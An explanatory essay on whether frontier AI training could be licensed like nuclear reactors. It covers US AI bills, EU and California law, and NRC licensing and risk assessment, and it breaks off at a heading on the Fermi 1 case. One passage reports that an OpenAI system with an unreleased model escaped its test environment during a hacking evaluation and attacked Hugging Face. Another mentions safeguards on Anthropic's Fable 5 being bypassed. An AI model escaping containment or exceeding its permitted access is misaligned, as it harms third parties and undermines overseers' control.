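# Is frontier AI training predictable enough to license like a reactor or an aircraft?

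## What a licence to train would decide, and who has proposed one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them by running very large computations on text, code and images. Since 2023 some legislators, and at times the heads of those companies, have proposed requiring a licence for this training. A government would grant the licence on conditions and could withdraw it, and training without one would be illegal.

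Governments already license some hazardous technologies. In the United States, a utility needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor, and a manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Officials in both fields decide *ex ante*, before the activity takes place, whereas a court hearing a liability claim decides after the damage. This is possible partly because engineers can calculate much of how a reactor or an aircraft will behave before anyone builds it. The main question here is whether AI developers can do the same for a model. The answer depends on which step in making a model the licence covers and what the regulator has to believe before granting it.

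### How a developer makes a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model trillions of fragments of text and has it guess each next fragment. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the same guesses would have been slightly better. The training loss measures how bad the guesses are, and it falls as the run goes on. The model picks up skills through this process rather than having them written in by the developer. Learning to guess the next line of a computer program, for example, teaches it some programming, and the developer tests it to find out how much.

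Lawmakers usually measure the size of this effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The figures in the bills are 10^25 and 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, so no developer would use that much compute by accident. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25.

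Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems and software repairs. This shapes the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon, and also adds skill, sometimes a lot. A training run consists of pretraining and post-training.

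The developer then evaluates the model, including with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do things that could cause severe harm. Staff typically use the model within the company before outsiders get it. The developer can release it by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights, which nobody can then recall. In practice, developers don't follow these stages in strict order, as they also test partly trained versions, build several products from one pretrained model and keep updating after release.

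A licence could fall at any of these points, and each later point gives the regulator more to look at.

| Permission comes before | What a regulator can examine | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Planned compute, data and design; security arrangements; results from smaller models | Everything the finished model can do |
| Post-training | The pretrained model, its measured loss, early tests | The skill and conduct that post-training will add |
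| Internal use | Tests on a nearly finished model | Its conduct over long stretches of real work inside the company |
| Release | Full evaluations and the record of internal use | What a very large number of users, some of them hostile, will get out of it |

A regulator that waits until release has an actual model to test, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026 an OpenAI system that included an unreleased model broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This happened during an internal safety test that prompted models to attempt complex attacks so that OpenAI could measure their hacking ability. A permission that applied only at release would have come too late.

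### Three things a licence might need someone to predict

Suppose the regulator must decide before pretraining starts whether a run is acceptable. That question can mean at least three different things, and people arguing about whether AI is predictable often switch between them.

One is a prediction that the training process will run to specification. It will use roughly the planned number of operations on the planned data and end near the loss that the developer forecast, without being ruined by a hardware fault or numerical instability. Developers can forecast the loss with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute.

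Another prediction is about what the finished model will be able to do, task by task. A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons cares about this far more than about loss, which is a single average over an enormous amount of text.

The last is a prediction that containment will limit the harm if the product turns out to be dangerous. For AI, containment includes security against theft of the weights, sealed test environments, monitoring, safeguards against misuse and the ability to shut the model down.

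Reactors, aircraft and AI may well score differently on these. A reactor makes heat, and nobody expects it to develop another function. The hard questions are how the process behaves when something breaks and whether the containment holds. An aircraft designer has to predict the product's speed, range and handling, but test pilots fly prototypes before the authority approves the design, so wrong predictions tend to show up with few people on board. For AI, the process looks more predictable than the product. Containment is difficult because it depends on the product. A test environment that safely holds a model that is bad at finding software flaws may not hold one that is good at it, as OpenAI's escaped system suggests.

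A developer who forecasts loss accurately has therefore matched only part of what a reactor's designer can show. Poor forecasts of capability need not rule out a licence if the developer can show that containment would hold across the plausible range of capabilities. The proposals of the past three years differ considerably in which of these kinds of evidence they would require, and few are explicit about it.

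### From Altman's agency to a testing duty

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. In his written testimony, he referred to licensing or registration for both development and release.

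Altman did not address a difficulty in that scheme. If the need for a licence depends on a model's capabilities, and the licence must come before training, then somebody has to predict those capabilities to know who must apply. The tests he described need a finished model, so his proposal makes most sense as a licence for the company, which would keep it by passing tests on each new model. Altman's position has also changed. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. By September 2026, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, counted him among the industry leaders calling for greater government oversight.

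The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework in September 2023. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. This would be a licence in the full sense, granted to the developer on the basis of its practices and procedures, without requiring anyone to forecast what a given training run would produce. The framework did not set a compute threshold or specify whether a company had to hold the licence before its first large run.

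Compute thresholds entered American law with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about current and planned training of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences), but they could proceed once they had reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a means of full shutdown before starting to train a model above 10^26 operations, if the training cost more than $100 million. Companies would still have decided for themselves whether to train, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never became law, included a finding that the federal government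 may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. Its sponsors also wanted any new requirements to leave room for new entrants.

Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained using more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, including classified evaluations and expert teams that attack the models as a sophisticated adversary would. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

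The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not cover training or internal use. The duty to take part begins earlier, because the bill counts anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer. A company could therefore have to give the department information while its model was still training, and face the daily fine for withholding it, but it would not need permission to continue training.

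Under S. 2938, a developer would have to take part in the tests and supply what the Secretary of Energy asks for, but it would not have to pass. The department would then give it a formal report on the risks, and no clause makes deployment depend on what the report contains. In effect, the bill postpones the licensing question. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures" based on the test data. This is a fairly sensible way to find out how well anyone can predict these models, but a weak safeguard during the first year. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is slow in a field where better algorithms keep making models more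 capable with the same compute.

### The Sanders-Casar bill: permission to train, or only to deploy?

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). Announcing the bill earlier that month, Sanders's office presented it as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their statements that each would stop or pause development if it could no longer operate a model safely.

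The bill permanently forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and temporarily pauses the development of "advanced" AI. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary that the pause covers systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. It starts at once and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has set clear rules.

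Press accounts differ on what would follow the pause. Cappelletti, for the Associated Press, wrote that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a permitting process for any work on advanced AI. The accounts are compatible because companies and models would need separate approvals. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department to build advanced AI, not only to sell it. For individual models, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit "pre-development plans" and later get final approval before public deployment.

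On that reading, Wilkins is right about the company and Cappelletti about the model. A firm without a charter could not lawfully train an advanced system, so the bill would in effect require a licence to train. The accounts do not establish whether a chartered firm could begin a run once it had submitted its plan, or would have to wait for the department to approve it. The phrase "final approval" hints only weakly at an earlier approval, and the new department might settle the point in its rules. The difference matters a lot here because a charter can be approved by judging the organisation, while approving a plan would mean judging a model that does not exist yet.

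The ban on superintelligence has the same problem to a greater degree, because a developer may be unable to recognise superintelligence until after training. The sponsors' response is to have the department monitor frontier systems at all stages for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. An inspector could, at least in principle, look for these in a partly trained model. The department would also have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, and its secretary could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed, according to Wilkins. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison.

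Casar defended mandatory rules by pointing to other industries, where companies cannot set safety requirements according to how much risk they are willing to take. That is a fair description of nuclear power and aviation, but it gives the department no guidance on what evidence to ask for in a pre-development plan. Critics in and outside the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors' seriousness but wanted a more measured approach.

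### A power to block is a different thing

A third approach came out of Senate talks between John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters reported the terms on 11 September 2026, citing unnamed aides and others close to the talks, and Stan (2026) summarised them in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should hold.

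This is a veto. If officials don't reach a decision, the model can be released, whereas under a licence the activity would stay illegal. That default decides many cases if nobody can say with confidence what a model will do. The draft's practical advantage is that officials can measure capabilities by the time of release instead of guessing at them, so a capability threshold becomes workable.

Two House bills of July 2026 are even less like licensing. The FRONTIER Act would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Companies that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. This is a containment measure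 and does not require anyone to predict what a training run will produce.

### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires permission to start a large training run. The EU comes closest to regulating the run itself. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The drafters reasoned that companies allocate compute well in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. This is about the only prediction about the training process that a developer can make with near certainty, since it concerns the developer's own plans.

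But the developer does not need the Commission's approval to make the model. It can keep training while the Commission reads the notice, and it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Notification also obliges it to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules with fines.

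California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law. China does control entry to the market. Companies must go through a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI services to the public there, but they need no such clearance to train a model.

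The US government has shown that it can halt access to a model without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reported in its article on the kill-switch bill. The department lifted the controls later that month. The government acted on evidence about a finished model, using a power that Congress had designed for another purpose.

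Congress has enacted none of the federal bills described here. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and President Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, talks on the Senate draft had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The White House issued an executive order and an industry accord on the same day, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super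 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The election changed the odds somewhat. Democrats won control of Congress, and Wilkins describes the Sanders-Casar bill as gaining support among them, though it is unclear whether the party's moderates will back it. As of early December 2026 the old Congress is still sitting, and S. 2938 and H.R. 10538 will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

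## How nuclear licensing predicts what a reactor will do

Nuclear power is the most developed precedent Congress has for an AI licence. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a permit, it must have reasonable assurance that the plant will not put the public at undue risk, and the company has to supply the evidence years before the plant exists. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical study for the AI Now Institute, argues that the extensive documentation is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it.

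### What an applicant calculates

The applicant first predicts how the chain reaction will behave. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Engineers use k for the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. Power holds steady when k is 1, rises when k is higher and falls when it is lower. The engineers calculate k for the planned arrangement of fuel, water and control rods, then calculate how it changes as the reactor heats up. In the light-water reactor, the standard American type, ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. If the water boils away, k drops below 1 and the chain reaction stops.

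The heat does not stop with the chain reaction, because the fragments of the split atoms go on decaying. A common approximation for this decay heat is

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. Take a reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The formula gives about 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day. A designer therefore knows how much heat the emergency systems must carry away, whatever caused the shutdown.

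The applicant must then show that the plant would withstand a list of specified events, called design-basis accidents, without harming people or the environment. These include a control rod shooting out of the core and a broken pipe, which has shaped American reactor design more than any other accident on the list.

### A broken pipe, worked through

In most light-water reactors the cooling water is at about 300 °C and stays liquid only because it is under roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes into steam and leaves the core in well under a minute. The fuel sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets very hot, it reacts with the steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the cladding brittle. It can then shatter when cold emergency water hits it, and the debris can block the flow of water.

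The NRC's rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets limits on the calculated result. The cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

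An analyst runs the calculation for pipe breaks of many sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring out of both ends. The older of two permitted methods uses deliberately pessimistic inputs. The eCFR text requires the power distribution within the core that gives the most severe result, and a fuel condition that yields the highest cladding temperature. The simulated accident normally starts with the reactor at 102 percent of its licensed power. The analyst also assumes that some safety equipment fails and that decay heat is 20 percent above a standard estimate. A computer program then simulates the accident moment by moment. The core loses its water and the cladding heats up, then tanks and pumps inject cold water, which rises around the fuel until the temperature peaks and falls.

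The highest peak from all these runs determines whether the design passes. For the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, it was 2,110 °F in the operator's safety analysis as of 2007, which was 90 °F below the limit. Since 1988 companies have also been able to use realistic inputs, but they must then compare the program with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. If a company finds an error that changes the peak by more than 50 °F, which is over half of Palo Verde's 2007 margin, it must report the error to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for correcting the problem.

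Engineers took a long time to make these programs trustworthy. In 1970 and 1971, a team in Idaho tested a small, electrically heated mock-up of a reactor, and most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break without reaching the core. American utilities were already running or building dozens of reactors whose safety analyses assumed the water would reach the core. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tightened its criteria, held long public hearings and issued the 2,200 °F rule in January 1974. In later tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, the cladding stayed cooler than the conservative programs had calculated. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed new limits because researchers had found more ways for the cladding to become brittle, but the old limits were still in the regulations in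 July 2026.

Nuclear engineers predict a reactor's behaviour by combining theory with evidence from tests and experience. The NRC explained in an October 2026 rule that applicants with newer kinds of design have to support their safety features with some combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience. A small test rig helps predict how the full plant will behave because the same equations govern both, and engineers know roughly which effects change with size. AI developers also experiment on small models first, but they have no comparable physical theory for predicting a large model's skills from those of a small one.

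### Counting the ways to fail

Design-basis analysis determines whether a plant would survive a given accident, but not how often accidents will happen or what would happen if several things went wrong together. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate both.

They begin with an initiating event, such as a small pipe leak, and estimate its frequency. Then they draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose that such a leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the branches that end in core damage might look like this:

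| After the leak | Chance of the failure | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods fail to stop the chain reaction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 × 10^-8 |
| Rods work, but both emergency pumps fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10^-7 |
| Rods and pumps work, but long-term cooling fails | 1 in 5,000 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| **Total** | | **3.1 × 10^-7** |

Each figure in the last column is the frequency of the leak multiplied by the chance of the failure. The total is about one core-damage accident from this kind of leak in 3 million reactor-years. The chances in the middle column come from fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to failures in its valves, motors and power supplies. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts.

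This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If 5 percent of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room or the same maintenance mistake made twice, the chance of losing both is about 6 in 10,000, six times the earlier figure. Or if operators misread their instruments and switch the pumps off in one leak out of 100, the total rises to about 1 × 10^-5, more than 30 times the original figure, even though the equipment is just as reliable.

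A full assessment repeats this for every initiating event analysts can think of and adds up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's benchmark is 1 × 10^-4, or one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Its staff use the benchmark to judge plants and proposed changes to them, but it is not a legal limit. Assessors can continue to two further levels, which Guerra and Khlaaf list as the release of radiation from the containment and the resulting illness, death and environmental damage.

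### The estimates and the accidents

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two American plants and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,000.

In 1978 a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The group liked the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Guerra and Khlaaf mention two of the weaknesses. The data on equipment reliability were poor, and the study overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

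Ten weeks later, on 28 March, about half the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting water escape, but an indicator in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically and was working. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977, but their core was not damaged because the reactor was at low power.

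Three Mile Island exposed weaknesses in the design-basis approach more than in Rasmussen's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Regulators had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, but the accident came from a small leak that the plant's equipment could have handled. As Guerra and Khlaaf point out, WASH-1400 had ranked this type of accident among the most probable, and PRA gained credibility as a result. The containment building also worked, and very little radioactive material reached the public.

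The only core melt in the American light-water fleet, at Three Mile Island, does little to refute the estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC can draw on almost 4,000 years of reactor operation, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). Over that period, the estimate implied 0.2 such accidents, or about an 18 percent chance of at least one.

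Power reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate implies one core-damage accident in that time, and the NRC's benchmark implies two. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The Fukushima accident destroyed three cores, which brings the total to five. The actual rate is therefore one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core in 4,000. Counts that include fuel melting at early and experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, are higher.

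The record is therefore three to five times worse than WASH-1400's central estimate, though within its upper bound. This comparison is rough, since WASH-1400 studied two American designs and Chernobyl was a very different reactor. There have also been too few accidents to determine the rate precisely. If accidents occur at random, three in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 2,300 and one in 32,000 reactor-years. After seven decades of nuclear power, it is still impossible to tell from experience whether the average reactor has met the benchmark.

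Engineers mostly understood the physics behind these accidents. Soviet specialists knew before 1986 that Chernobyl's type of reactor could gain power as it lost water, because graphite rather than water slowed its neutrons. But nobody had properly explained the danger to the operators, who ran a test in an unstable state with safety systems switched off. At Fukushima, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the design allowed for, and it flooded the emergency generators and switchgear together. Shared causes like this invalidate event-tree calculations that multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Engineers could calculate well enough what happens to a core that loses its cooling for hours, but they were much worse at predicting how this would happen or how often.

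Nuclear power is a less demanding precedent for AI than its reputation suggests, because regulators licensed reactors with only a loose idea of how often they would fail. But they knew how much radioactive material a core held, so they knew what a failure would release and could require a building to hold it in. A regulator licensing a training run would be unsure both how often harm might occur and what would need to be contained.

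### Three routes to a licence

American law offers three ways to license a reactor based on this evidence, each named after a part of the federal code. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes Part 50 as a two-step process and Part 52 as a one-step process, both largely tailored to big light-water reactors. The third, Part 53, is new and optional.

| Route | What the NRC approves | How it judges safety |
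|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | A construction permit on a preliminary design, then an operating licence on the final one | Mostly fixed criteria, with PRA as a supplement |
| Part 52 (1989) | One combined licence to build and operate, which can rely on a pre-approved design and site | Much the same criteria, settled earlier |
| Part 53 (2026) | Either sequence | Broad safety goals, with PRA at the centre |

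Under Part 50, a utility can start building before it has finished the design, and the NRC can grant a construction permit while some safety questions are still open. The utility bears the risk that resolving them will be expensive. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent more than $5 billion on a reactor that never went into commercial service, largely because state and local officials would not take part in an evacuation plan. Companies still choose this route for new designs. In summer 2026, NRC staff recommended a construction permit for a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, according to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*.

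The NRC created Part 52 to resolve such questions early. An applicant for a combined licence needs an essentially complete design. Before loading fuel, the builder must complete a list of inspections and tests, set out in the licence, to show that the plant matches what the NRC approved. The approved design is hard to change. At Vogtle in Georgia, site of the two newest large American reactors, the company had to ask permission for design changes that the NRC now concedes may not have mattered for safety. Part 52 suits a company that intends to build the same reactor many times. AI developers rarely train the same frontier model twice, so a certified design would be of little use to them.

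Both older routes are poorly suited to new technology. A cladding limit of 2,200 °F, for example, can't be applied to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, which has no cladding. Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026, replaces many such figures with goals that apply to any design. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes one fixed limit that remains, a radiation dose of 25 rem from a design-basis accident, which is roughly what an American gets from natural sources in 80 years. For other events, the applicant proposes its own measures of risk and the NRC decides whether to accept them, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. Licensing therefore depends more on PRA for the designs with the least operating history, even though PRA's inputs are weakest for those designs.

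### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. His executive order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. It also required the NRC to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, under which plants must keep radiation exposure as far below the legal limits as is reasonable.

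Some of the changes are final. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the NRC's procedure for the hearings it must hold before licensing a reactor. In October the agency adopted a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals and test results from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. In November it announced that its independent safety advisers would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). That change takes effect 75 days after publication unless it draws significant objections.

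The NRC published the largest package of changes as a 553-page proposal in July 2026. It would change how applicants make predictions as well as how fast the agency reviews them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", let companies propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits, and remove detailed references to loss-of-coolant analysis from the requirements for a construction permit. In some cases, the NRC would approve a company's procedure for validating its simulation methods instead of reviewing each new method. A separate proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) but keep the dose limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commissioners might review the final licensing rule around the end of 2026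 or early in 2027.

Guerra and Khlaaf criticised the whole programme in November 2025, before most of these texts existed. They call the 18-month deadline arbitrary because it applies whether or not a design has a safety record. They argue that the NRC has lost independence because an order of February 2025 put its rulemaking under White House oversight. They also object to a Department of Energy pilot programme in which reactors need no NRC licence and the department promises the designs it approves a fast track to one later. They think the industry's good record comes from the practices that the government is weakening, and that AI companies' demand for electricity is a main reason for the hurry.

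The reformers answer that much of the old system raised costs without improving safety. Applicants with unusual designs have had to seek exemptions from rules that were never meant for them, which Nieh called "inefficient" and "not predictable". A company that adopts a more accurate simulation may need a licence amendment because its safety report describes the old one. Nieh also asked how designers applying ALARA could know how much shielding was reasonable when people disagree about what "reasonable" means. "This rulemaking is raising the bar on clarity," he said, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The agency estimates that the licensing package could save up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

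The October rule addresses part of the criticism. Applicants who rely on a demonstration reactor must still comply with the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The objection to the deadline is harder to dismiss, because eighteen months may be too short to review a design that nobody has run, even if it is plenty for a familiar light-water reactor. In principle, the NRC can meet the deadline by rejecting an application, and in 2022 it rejected one from the start-up Oklo because it lacked information about possible accidents. Rejecting applications may be more difficult for an agency under White House oversight with orders to speed up.

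The NRC has allowed Long Mott Energy to build four small gas-cooled reactors beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas, without the conventional containment building that limited the release of radioactive material at Three Mile Island. The designer relies instead on tough coatings around each fuel particle to hold the radioactive material in. If the coatings perform as calculated, a containment building would add little protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* calls the permit a sign of a broken regulator. The NRC has accepted the prediction about the coatings for construction, and the company will need a separate licence to operate the reactors.

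## The Fermi reactor, permitted before its safety was shown

Long Mott Energy can start building on the basis of a prediction because of a practice that dates from the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, would let a company start building a reactor while important safety questions were still open, and decide later whether the company could run it. Labour unions challenged this practice in court over Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, but lost, and part of the reactor's core melted five years later.

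### A permit with the main questions open

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a consortium of utilities and equipment manufacturers, applied on 7 January 1956 to build a fast breeder on the shore of Lake Erie. In a fast breeder, neutrons split atoms without slowing much first. Neutrons that escape the core turn the ordinary uranium around it into plutonium, which is also a fuel. PRDC's reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Liquid sodium would cool the reactor.

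Engineers had little experience with such machines. About half the core of EBR-I, a small breeder in Idaho, had melted less than six weeks before PRDC applied. Designers want the neutron ratio k to fall as a reactor heats up, so that a rise in power corrects itself. In EBR-I, heating could push k up instead. Investigators later found that this happened because the fuel rods had bent towards each other, but in early 1956 nobody could rule out a cause that would make a larger breeder uncontrollable.

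In June 1956, the Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they knew of no evidence that the reactor was unsafe at that site, but had too little information to give assurance that it was safe. They wanted more experiments and doubted that the results would come in time. The Supreme Court later described their report as "at best noncommittal", which understates the committee's doubts.

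The commissioners granted the permit on 4 August by three votes to one, without a public hearing. PRDC could not operate the reactor until a final hazards report gave reasonable assurance that the public would be safe. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, conceded that getting this assurance might take some time but thought the chances were very good. PRDC broke ground on 8 August. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had told a congressional committee in June that he would attend the ceremony.

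Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, then intervened, and the Commission held long hearings. In December 1958, in its Finding 22, it found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk to the public. Its final decision of May 1959 repeated the finding but inserted the words "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit".

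The Commission said it would want more assurance before it licensed operation. It admitted that nobody had positively established that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It expected theory, experiments and experience with other breeders to settle the question before PRDC finished building. The Commission was therefore predicting how research would progress as well as how a reactor would behave. Some witnesses had urged a prototype at a remote site, but the Commission saw no need for one unless the research on meltdowns proved inconclusive.

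### Two courts disagree

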